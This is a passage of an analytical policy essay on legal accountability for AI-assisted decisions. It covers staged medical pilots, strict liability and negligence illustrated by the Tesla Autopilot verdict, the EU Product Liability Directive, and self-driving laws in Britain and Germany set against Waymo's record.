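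These figures assume that the physician notices every error, but most of the evidence in this debate suggests otherwise. The dermatologists who reviewed CORA's answers caught 34% of its errors. If Nolla's reviewers did no better, the true error rate could be nearly 9% even after a first stage with no *reported* errors. Acne prescriptions may be easier to check than exam questions, so the catch rate could be much higher, but somebody has to measure it. One way is to add a few prescriptions with known errors and see whether the physician stops them. Another is to have the physician choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to decide first.

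The weekly sample is even worse at finding rare errors. If the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, 1% of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random, the sample has about an 18% chance of including any of that week's four errors. Finding the first error would take between five and six weeks on average, and by then the AI would have made about 22. Following up with patients and giving them an easy way to report bad reactions would probably reveal problems sooner.

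The risk may be acceptable for skin creams from a short list, because the list limits how much harm a mistake can do and patients who wait months for an appointment also suffer. The same schedule would be much too short for insulin or blood thinners. The number of patients in each stage should depend on how serious an error could be, and a system should not move to the next stage just because it has reached its 100th patient. The regulator should also set a maximum error rate and return the system to full review if it exceeds that rate.

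### Can regulators do the job?

Approval depends on a regulator that can tell a good application from a bad one. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that AI companies often have far more resources than their regulators. They would charge companies for licences, as the FDA does for drug applications, and begin with the largest firms. For example, a company might have to show that its system is fair and accurate once it affects more than a million people. That threshold would keep the work manageable, but it would miss a benefits algorithm in a state with 50,000 claimants, which can still ruin lives. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that a start-up's software for scoring students could also be highly risky, so they want lighter rules for small firms rather than exemptions.

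Tschider also doubts that agencies are always as expert as their reputation suggests. She still wants rules that apply before harm occurs, because lawsuits come only afterwards.

A regulator funded by application fees has a reason to keep its applicants happy. Malgieri and Pasquale report that some leading AI developers are calling for licences. Those companies may sincerely fear the technology, but they can also afford an expensive application better than their competitors can. Charging the fee whether or not the licence is granted would help a little. Publishing the test results and using a laboratory that the applicant did not choose would help more. Green's public stage would also offer some protection by giving opponents a formal chance to object.

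Tschider rejects a general certification scheme. Her main reason is that it would raise costs mostly for start-ups and small businesses, and she also expects it to slow innovation. She accepts that approval may make sense in riskier areas, such as medical devices. Elsewhere she favours having companies write their own plans for meeting goals set by law, as American health-privacy law already does. This is cheaper and more flexible, but a company could write a good plan for training its reviewers and never find out whether they catch errors. For high-stakes uses, the plan would at least have to include the measured share of errors that the company's reviewers catch. Public test sets and subsidised trials could lower the cost for small firms without lowering the standard.

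Updates may be the hardest problem, because a company can replace an AI model overnight. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a study that found ChatGPT had become much worse within months at identifying prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, showed that the test had contained only primes, and that the model had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". Its ability may not have changed, but an approval based on the earlier answers would still have been worthless. The same problem arises when a new model improves a system. IT之家 reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from better underlying models, which other companies make. Approval of MAI-DxO with one of those models would be little evidence of its safety with the next.

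Requiring a full new application for every update would keep patients on worse software. Since the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, so that the maker can make those changes without applying again. A staged pilot needs a similar rule for updates. If Nolla Health replaced its model after the 500th patient, the record from the first 500 would apply only to the old model, and the physician should go back to approving every prescription until the new model had an equally good record.

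## What would strict liability on providers change?

Even a system that a regulator has approved will make some mistakes. Under strict liability the provider bears the cost of them, so no regulator has to decide in advance which systems are good enough. A provider that expects to pay for every error has its own reasons to fix the system, improve the review or stop selling.

Damages claims often work differently today if a person was supposed to supervise the system, because the provider can blame that person.

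### How a driver's fault cut Tesla's bill

*Benavides v. Tesla* began with a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

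In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that "McGee alone caused the crash." He was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision. Tesla usually blames the driver in Autopilot cases, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first trial in which the victim was a third party.

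The plaintiffs replied that Tesla's design let an obviously inattentive driver keep using Autopilot. A pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) set out the evidence. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings, or about once per 100-mile commute. Each lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so he would pull over and restart the car. On the day of the crash, he had been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout. One expert argued that a week's suspension after each lockout would have prevented the crash. Another argued that a camera would have detected his inattention sooner than a sensor that only checked for hands on the wheel. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for obstacles.

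In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, and Tesla's share was about $43 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The division of fault reduced only the compensation, so the total against Tesla was about $243 million.

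The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla wants no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to its share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

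| If Tesla remains liable and the appeals court... | Tesla pays | Compared with the victims' losses |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the judgment alone | $243 million | 188% |
| limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $170 million | 132% |
| limits them to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85 million | 66% |
| removes them | $43 million | 33% |

Most providers should expect a result like the one in the bottom row. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of egregious wrongdoing for punitive damages, and in 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case. A company that sells a scoring system with an ordinary error rate would rarely face punitive damages.

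Many claims also end without a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire engine and killed the driver, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. The terms are confidential, so regulators and other drivers can't learn how much Tesla paid.

### Why a third of the bill may not be enough

A provider that pays only part of the damage may find it cheaper to leave a fault in place. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 20% of the 5,000 errors, so 4,000 get through. If each causes €2,000 of harm, the loss is €8 million. A €3 million repair that prevented half of that loss would be worth making.

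| Cost to the provider, in millions of euros | Provider pays a third | Provider pays everything | Provider owes everything, but one victim in three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages without the repair | 2.67 | 8 | 2.67 |
| Damages with the repair | 1.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Saving from the repair | 1.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Is the saving more than €3 million? | No | Yes | No |

Making the provider liable for all of each loss, rather than a third, will lead it to make the repair only if more than three-quarters of victims claim. The repair pays for itself when 4*sq* is greater than 3, where *s* is the provider's share of each loss and *q* is the share of victims who claim. When the provider owes the whole loss, *s* is 1, so *q* must be greater than 3/4.

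Strict liability relies on victims to bring claims, which is a lot to expect. Someone who has lost €2,000 may not know that software was involved, and few lawyers would take the case. A legislature could let an organisation sue on behalf of many victims, or triple the damages if only a third of victims are likely to claim. Tripling would restore the provider's incentive, but victims who claimed would receive three times their loss and the rest would receive nothing.

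The provider could also improve the human review instead of the software. A better interface that raised the reviewer's catch rate from 20% to 60% would cut missed errors from 4,000 to 2,000, which also halves the loss. Under strict liability, the provider can choose whichever improvement is cheaper.

### Would negligence do the same job?

In principle, negligence law could also lead providers to make the same repair. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the repair costs €3 million and prevents €4 million of harm, so a provider that skips it is negligent.

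But a victim would have to prove that the repair existed and roughly what it would have cost, and the provider has most of that information. Under strict liability the victim would have to prove neither, and the provider would have a reason to look for repairs that no outsider would know about.

The two rules also differ after the provider has made the repair, because the system still causes €4 million of harm a year. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss because the provider has been careful. Under strict liability, the provider pays and has to recover the money through its prices. If the system is worth only €3 million a year to its customers, they will stop buying it. Strict liability can therefore remove a harmful product from the market without a ban or a regulator having to collect the figures.

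Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* reports that scholars who favour strict liability for AI argue that a manufacturer that bears the cost of harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. EU lawmakers went further when they revised their product-liability rules, calling liability without fault the "sole means" of adequately solving the problem of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

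The most serious objection is that strict liability could discourage hospitals from using strong systems that cause less harm than doctors. Suppose doctors working alone would make 10,000 errors in the same million decisions, causing €20 million of harm, and that they pay only when they are careless. The system and its reviewer cause €8 million of harm. If the provider has to pay for all of it and raises its price to match, a hospital may find it cheaper to keep the doctors working alone, even though they cause more than twice as much harm. The provider cannot offset its liability by charging the 6,000 people its system spared.

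Business groups make a broader version of this objection in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. They warn that manufacturers would become "insurers of all injuries" related to their new products and would abandon features that save lives. The warning fits a rule that makes the provider liable for every error better than it fits *Benavides*, where the plaintiffs had to prove that Tesla's design or warnings were defective. A legislature could meet the objection by also making hospitals strictly liable for their doctors' mistakes, or by still requiring proof of a defect.

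### Tschider's rule: assume that nobody is watching

Tschider rejects strict liability, but she also wants to stop providers from avoiding liability by blaming the reviewer. Defendants have long been able to argue that the user's own mistake caused the harm, and she points out that a human in the loop gives them more chances to do so. In a minority of American states, a plaintiff who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. Providers also use contracts to limit their liability or shift it to their customers, and some now require consumers to supervise AI they cannot understand. Tschider would shift liability to "humans outside the loop", the people who design, train and test the system.

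Under her design standard from the previous section, a court would treat an AI system as defective if it was unsafe without a supervisor, unless the developer had properly prepared that supervisor. In *Benavides*, Tesla would have had to show that McGee was ready to supervise a car that could drive through a stop sign, which would have been difficult given his 23 lockouts.

Tschider's rule puts the burden of proof in a better place than the proposal to make providers strictly liable once a test shows that review has failed. An untested reviewer is no defence under her rule, so the provider has a reason to test. If liability began only with a failed test, the provider would have a good reason never to run one.

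A lot depends on what counts as preparation. If a training certificate were enough, even the misled physicians in the Pakistan trial would qualify. Tschider's rule is also narrower than strict liability, because a provider whose system was safe enough on its own would owe nothing for the system's remaining errors. That would protect the provider of the strong system in the hospital example, but patients harmed by those errors would bear their own losses.

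### Htin's rule: define reasonable care

Htin would keep negligence but wants courts to say more precisely what care requires. He thinks the Hand formula fails when a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see. Checking its output is then practically impossible, so the burden of checking (*B*) approaches infinity. A doctor who fails to check may therefore not be negligent, and the patient could have no one to sue.

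He proposes three duties:

- **The deployer must give reviewers a job they can do.** A court might have judges record their reasoning before they see a risk score, and a hospital would train doctors on cases in which the AI fails.
- **The developer must show that the system is robust.** If it causes harm that nobody can explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent. The developer could rebut this by proving that it followed a recognised standard, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework.
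- **Both must keep watching the system after its release.** Deployers would report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and a developer that left a known fault unrepaired would be negligent.

Under the presumption, victims would not have to explain a system that its own developers may not understand. The defence is a weakness, though, because it rewards following procedure. In the running example, the provider could document every step of the framework, decide against the €3 million repair and still go to court with evidence of reasonable care. Texas already protects developers who follow such frameworks, according to Htin. A defence based on measured results, including how many errors get past the reviewer, would be safer.

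Htin does not attempt a full comparison of negligence and strict liability, but he gives several reasons for preferring negligence. He argues that strict liability for unforeseeable harm would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development. He also thinks strict liability is better suited to products that stay the same after sale than to AI, which changes. The EU's new law addresses the last two objections.

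### What EU law will require

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that enter the market or come into use after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier products.

The recitals, or explanatory notes, at the front of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, pre-publication text) confirm that software is a product, including an AI system that customers use online. They also confirm that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove carelessness.

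A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes lapses in concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider that knows reviewers tend to accept the system's output therefore cannot escape liability just by telling them to be careful.

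Under Article 13 of the directive, another person's act or omission also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, so a provider cannot pay a victim less by blaming a separate reviewer. If a doctor approves a defective system's wrong diagnosis, the patient can claim the full loss from the provider. Under the same rule, McGee's 67% of the fault would not have reduced the compensation that Tesla owed Benavides's estate and Angulo. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault. McGee himself might have recovered little if he had been hurt, so providers could still blame the driver in many claims by drivers.

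Victims get some help with proof. The court must presume a defect if the provider withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Htin's summary leaves out the requirement of excessive difficulty, which makes the rule sound more generous than it is. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

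Under these rules, a victim could use a failed review test as evidence against the provider. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, the victim could argue that a system whose errors overseers cannot detect breaches Article 14, and ask the court to presume that the system is defective. No court has ruled on this argument.

The provider keeps some defences, including proof that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. It cannot argue that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from a later software update under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Htin preferred negligence partly because products change, but the directive already deals with this.

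The directive is still narrower than the rule in the €8 million example, where the provider paid for every error that got through. Under the directive, the provider pays only for harm caused by a defect. The directive doesn't specify an error rate that makes a system defective, so it is unclear whether a system that is wrong once in 200 decisions would qualify. The answer may differ between a device that keeps a patient alive and an app that identifies moles.

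### Why a refused loan may not count

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. According to its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

This leaves out much of the harm that human reviewers are supposed to prevent. If a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects an applicant, she loses money or an opportunity but suffers no injury, so she could not claim, even if the system discriminated against her because she is a woman. The same is true of a wrongly cancelled benefit or an unfair job rejection. A man whom police arrest on a false face match could probably claim only if he developed a medically recognised psychological condition and could link it to a defect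 in the software.

In the running example, if each €2,000 loss is a cancelled benefit, the provider owes nothing under the directive even if every victim files a claim, so the €3 million repair would save it nothing in damages.

Victims can still use other laws, such as data-protection law, discrimination law or national rules on negligence. The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make some of those claims easier by adjusting court procedure, because it is hard to prove what an AI system did. It would not have made providers strictly liable. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

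A legislature that wants strict liability for credit or benefits decisions would have to name the resulting losses in the law and say how courts should measure them. An applicant wrongly refused a €10,000 loan has not lost €10,000, and may have borrowed elsewhere at a slightly higher rate. A fixed payment for each wrong decision would be easier to administer and would still give the provider a reason to reduce errors, but somebody would have to establish that the decision was wrong.

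### When the provider cannot pay

Strict liability has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt either way. Suppose the provider in the example has €5 million. Without the repair, it owes €8 million and goes bankrupt. With the repair, it has €2 million left, owes €4 million and still goes bankrupt. The repair would prevent €4 million of harm but save the provider nothing. Only a provider with more than €7 million would be better off making the repair.

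Rare disasters make the problem worse. If a system has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion of harm, the expected harm is €10 million a year. A provider with €50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only €500,000. Bauer also cites research showing that companies may arrange their finances to keep assets out of claimants' reach.

Insurance could help if insurers inspect systems and charge more for dangerous ones. Htin expects insurers to collect accident data from many companies and reward safety measures with lower premiums. But Bauer reports that exclusions for generative AI entered insurance policies in January 2026, and in his model they leave the provider with only its own capital to back its promises. The exclusions may not affect older scoring models, but for generative AI they reduce the money available to victims and remove an outsider with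 a reason to check the product.

A legislature could require proof of insurance before anyone sells a high-risk system, much as many countries require drivers to be insured. If no insurer offered cover, the requirement would amount to a ban on the system. Insurers might refuse because the system is dangerous, but they might also have too little data to set a price, so a regulator should be able to accept other security, such as money in a reserved account.

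The EU directive does not require insurance, but it lets member states set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate the victims of insolvent manufacturers. Such a scheme would pay victims without giving a nearly bankrupt provider any new reason to be careful. If the industry funded the scheme and each company's contributions rose with its measured error rate, companies would have some of the incentive to reduce errors that insurance premiums can create.

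### Open-source developers and careless deployers

Htin worries that strict liability would make open-source developers pay for other people's misuse of their work. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company sells a product that contains this software, the company is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software or take users' personal data in exchange for it, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

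An organisation that builds its own system from a free model cannot always shift liability to the model's developer, either. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that turned an open model into a diagnostic tool could therefore be liable as its manufacturer, although a court would first have to decide whether the hospital had developed a product or merely installed one.

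Most deployers buy a finished system, and they can make human review of its output much worse. Suppose a hospital halves the time its staff have for each case, and their catch rate falls from 20% to 5%. In the running example, 4,750 errors would get through instead of 4,000, adding €1.5 million of harm. If patients can recover everything from the provider and the hospital pays nothing, the hospital keeps its savings on staff while the provider pays for the added harm.

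The provider should still pay the patients in full, because patients cannot be expected to work out who caused which part of the loss. The provider should then be able to recover the extra €1.5 million from the hospital if it can prove that the hospital broke the agreed conditions of review. The EU directive leaves such claims between companies largely to national law. Logs of how long staff spent on each case would help settle these claims.

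Deployers should also be liable when their reviewers change correct outputs to wrong ones. Otherwise a provider could profit from encouraging too many overrides. Suppose a new interface raises the catch rate from 20% to 40%, which saves the provider €2 million, but also leads reviewers to wrongly override 0.3% of correct outputs. That adds 2,985 errors and almost €6 million of harm, none of it caused by a defect in the system's output. A hospital that had to pay for those errors would refuse the interface or insist that the provider share the cost.

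Contracts could undo much of this. The directive prevents a provider from limiting its liability to an injured person, but not from requiring the hospital to repay what the provider pays out. A large provider could demand that promise from every small clinic, and the clinics would then pay for defects they could not see or repair. To preserve the provider's incentive, the law would have to make such a promise unenforceable except for the share of the harm that the clinic's own carelessness caused.

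## How have self-driving laws replaced the monitoring driver?

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not rely on the driver to catch a self-driving car's mistakes. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely while nobody watches the road. A company then has continuing responsibility for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat commits no offence if the car runs a red light. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so the evidence about cars without a supervising driver still comes mainly from the United States.

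### Why the Law Commissions rejected passive monitoring

The Act builds on a four-year review by two official law-reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The review ended with their report *Automated Vehicles* (2022). Research on attention had shown that people find it harder to watch a task passively than to take part in it. Once their minds wander, they can barely react to an imminent collision.

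The commissions wanted a sharp legal line between driver assistance and self-driving because "humans either pay attention or they do not", though they accepted that the technical difference is one of degree. If drivers are told that they may look away, the law cannot fairly hold them responsible for missing a hazard. The commissions cited Koopman and Osyk's warning that a system can fail often enough to be dangerous but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert. A sharp line also gives companies a commercial reason to build cars that are safe without monitoring, since only those cars free the driver to do something else.

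Other countries and standards bodies had tried compromises. Under the engineering standard that defines Level 2, drivers using a Level 3 system may look away but are still expected to respond to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre. The Law Commissions thought this asked too much, because even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. French law requires the user of a Level 3 car to take over to let an emergency vehicle pass, but a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear the siren. The commissions suspected that these duties are based on the system's limits rather than on what a distracted person can do. They also feared that companies would use the duties to blame users for the system's failures, which is the misplaced blame Elish described.

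The commissions did keep one task for the person. A car may issue a "transition demand", an alert telling the person to take over within a set time. The commissions distinguished responding to an alert from monitoring, since people can notice a ringing telephone without having listened for it. But nobody knows how much time a distracted person needs. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres. The commissions left the length of the takeover period to the approval process.

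More usefully, they planned for the person failing to take over. The car should then at least come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The company should also give the regulator data on how likely users are to miss the demand.

### What a car and its company have to show

To pass the Act's self-driving test, a car must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and be capable of doing so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A system that is safe only with an attentive driver therefore fails. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways but fail in cities. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

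Ministers must publish principles for judging safety, which Parliament must approve. The principles must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for British roads to be safer than they would be without these cars. The commissions had consulted on this standard and two others: a driver who never causes an accident, and the average driver. Respondents disagreed, so the commissions left the choice to the government. The average-driver standard is easier to meet than the careful one because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted.

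The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to judge cars by their behaviour. Its draft principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be just as safe. The approach is practical because an examiner can observe behaviour before a car goes on sale, but a short test is unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in a million miles. The Act also requires ministers to assess the whole fleet's performance every year, which should reveal such a fault.

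Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. This may be the manufacturer, the software developer or a joint venture. It must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing, which reduces the risk that it cannot pay. The government can suspend an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, or on suspicion while it investigates. If a car can travel with nobody in charge on board, ministers can require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

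### What the person in the driver's seat still has to do

The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and provides that they commit no offence arising from the way the car drives itself. This immunity can continue briefly after they take over, if the car created the danger and they then drive as well as a careful driver could.

Self-driving laws keep the driver's other duties. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from a British transport-safety organisation, lists maintenance, roadworthiness and taking back control when the car signals that they must. The immunity covers the car's driving but not the person's condition, so a driver who is drunk still commits an offence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking by someone who then leaves the car, or deliberately tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

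The immunity also ends if the person ignores a transition demand until the time runs out. But it returns if the offence happened because the car failed to meet the requirement to deal safely with the lack of a response.

In court, users-in-charge have to prove that the system was engaged and, in most cases, that they had not let a transition demand expire. Their best evidence will usually be the car's records, and without reliable records an innocent person could struggle to use the immunity. The commissions recommended requirements for storing and sharing data.

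### One crash under two sets of rules

Suppose a car on a British motorway fails to recognise a broken-down van and hits it, injuring the van's driver. The person at the wheel is reading messages, and the car gives no warning.

| | Level 2 car | Authorised self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Who may face prosecution? | The driver, for careless or dangerous driving | Not the user-in-charge for the way the car drove; the company if it hid safety information |
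| Who pays the injured person? | The driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault | The car's insurer, without proof that anyone was at fault |
| Who has to change the system? | Nobody automatically; a regulator may order a recall if it finds a safety defect | The company, or the government can suspend its authorisation |

In the Level 2 case, investigators can legally attribute the crash to the driver's failure to watch the road and stop there, even though many other drivers would have missed the van too. They can't do this in the self-driving case, where the Law Commissions wanted the regulator and the company to work out what happened and use the answer to prevent the next crash.

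The rule on payment comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which also covers an insured person injured in their own self-driving car. An inattentive Level 2 driver who is hurt, however, may recover little.

However, the British scheme does not make the provider strictly liable. The insurer pays first and can recover the money from the provider only by showing that the provider is legally liable, for example because the car was defective. The commissions saw problems in how product-liability law treats software, but did not think reform was essential before self-driving cars arrived. If insurers cannot recover the money, car owners will pay for the system's errors through their premiums. The provider's main reason to fix its software would then be the threat of losing its authorisation.

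In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose that makers of highly automated cars finance a fund to compensate people injured in crashes arising from the operation of those cars. The fund would replace lawsuits over these injuries, and victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Manufacturers would sometimes pay for crashes they could not have prevented, but nobody would have to argue in court about which line of code caused a collision. Like other industry-funded schemes, the fund would encourage safety only if safer companies paid less.

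Some manufacturers have volunteered to accept liability. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept it in full whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system causes while driving in the limited motorway conditions where it can be used. These promises show that a company confident in its system may accept the risk, at least where it chooses the roads and the speed. They are a poor substitute for a legal rule, because the companies with the worst systems may be the least likely to volunteer.

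### Germany keeps more of the human's role

Germany changed its road-traffic law in 2017 to allow cars that drive themselves under some conditions. The driver may look away but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. The driver must take over when the car signals for it, or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer apply.

That second duty is the important difference from the British Act. When Germany's upper house debated the change, the examples of obvious circumstances included important road signs and bad weather. The Law Commissions doubted that a person who was not concentrating would notice a sign, let alone that the car had disobeyed it. After a crash, a German court might therefore have to decide whether a driver who was entitled to look away should still have seen the problem. Under the British rule, the court would only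 have to check whether the car issued a proper demand.

A 2021 German law goes further and allows cars with no driver in approved operating areas. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor does not steer, and mainly responds to signals from the car. The commissions made a similar distinction for Britain. Remote staff may help when a car signals that it needs help, but a car that is safe only because someone is watching it on a screen does not meet the test for self-driving.

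### London's robotaxis still have drivers

Britain has not yet authorised any car under the new test. It cannot do so until the safety principles take effect, and the government plans to put them before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The law firm Jones Day expects the full Act to start coming into force in late 2027 (*Driverless vehicles on British roads*, 2026).

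The government brought one part forward, and since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in trials with or without a driver. But when Uber and the British company Wayve launched a paid service in London on 3 September, they used an ordinary private-hire licence. Every car has a licensed driver who must be ready to intervene and who remains legally responsible throughout the journey, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). When the service launched, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

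So London's passengers ride under the arrangement the Law Commissions criticised, in which a person watches a machine that usually drives well. A safety driver may be a sensible precaution while a company gathers evidence, but Uber's crash in Tempe showed that the driver's attention needs testing as much as the software does.

A driverless service in London would also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urged the authority to set demanding conditions. The committee had heard about cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and interacting poorly with emergency services. It was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply in London.

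### What happened when cars drove alone

Most of those results come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. An earlier study of insurance claims, which used Waymo's data and covered 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to the Department for Transport.

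Waymo produced the larger analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Britain's standard is the careful driver, while Waymo's comparison group includes careless ones. Even if careful drivers had only half as many injury crashes per mile as that group, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer than the careful drivers. The two would be level only if careful drivers had 82% fewer injury crashes than the comparison group.

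Differences in death rates are harder to detect. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. At that rate, only three or four people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. A company could halve or double that rate without the difference showing clearly in the data.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent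 hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, the second time that year it had halted them in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

An attentive human driver would probably have seen the closure and stopped, so removing the driver was a disadvantage here. The case also showed that one fault can send several cars in a fleet into the same road works. But the regulator could change the company's permit without waiting for an injury or arguing about who was watching the road. It banned the cars only from freeways, where the fault was dangerous, and left them on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. The ban is compatible with the 82% figure, because a system can be safer than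 people overall and still be unfit for one of its uses.

### Why this may not work for benefits or credit

Driving suits this kind of law because its failures are easy to see. A crash leaves damage, usually an insurance claim, and often a victim who knows what happened. Regulators can compare the number of crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers. By contrast, a wrongly refused loan may go undetected because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

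Suppose a lender's system refuses 1,000 people, of whom 300 would have repaid. The lender would record 1,000 avoided risks and no errors. To estimate how many refusals were mistakes, it could lend to 100 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. If 30 repaid, the share of good borrowers among all those refused would probably lie between 22% and 40%. The lender would have made 70 bad loans, so few lenders will do this unless a regulator insists.

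Benefits decisions are easier to check when fixed rules determine who qualifies. Experts can then re-examine a random sample of refusals, much as auditors examined Michigan's fraud accusations. When a decision needs discretion, the experts may disagree about the right answer. A caseworker weighing a family's circumstances has no equivalent of the driver's licensing test or the widely shared idea of competent driving.

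A self-driving car that can't handle a situation can also stop and turn on its hazard lights, but a benefits system that stops making decisions leaves people without money. For existing claimants, a legislature could require payments to continue until a person reviews the case. For a new applicant who needs rent this week, both waiting and refusal do harm, so there may be no equivalent of a safe stop.

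Finally, the British scheme could build on compulsory motor insurance, which already paid people injured on the road. Nobody has to insure applicants against a wrong credit score, so a legislature that copied the self-driving test for credit or benefits would have to create a way to compensate them. It would also have to make lenders and agencies hand over records of their refusals. A driver's video helped California learn of one of Waymo's faults, but a regulator of credit scoring would have to search for errors itself.

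## Who answers for a decision that no person reviewed?

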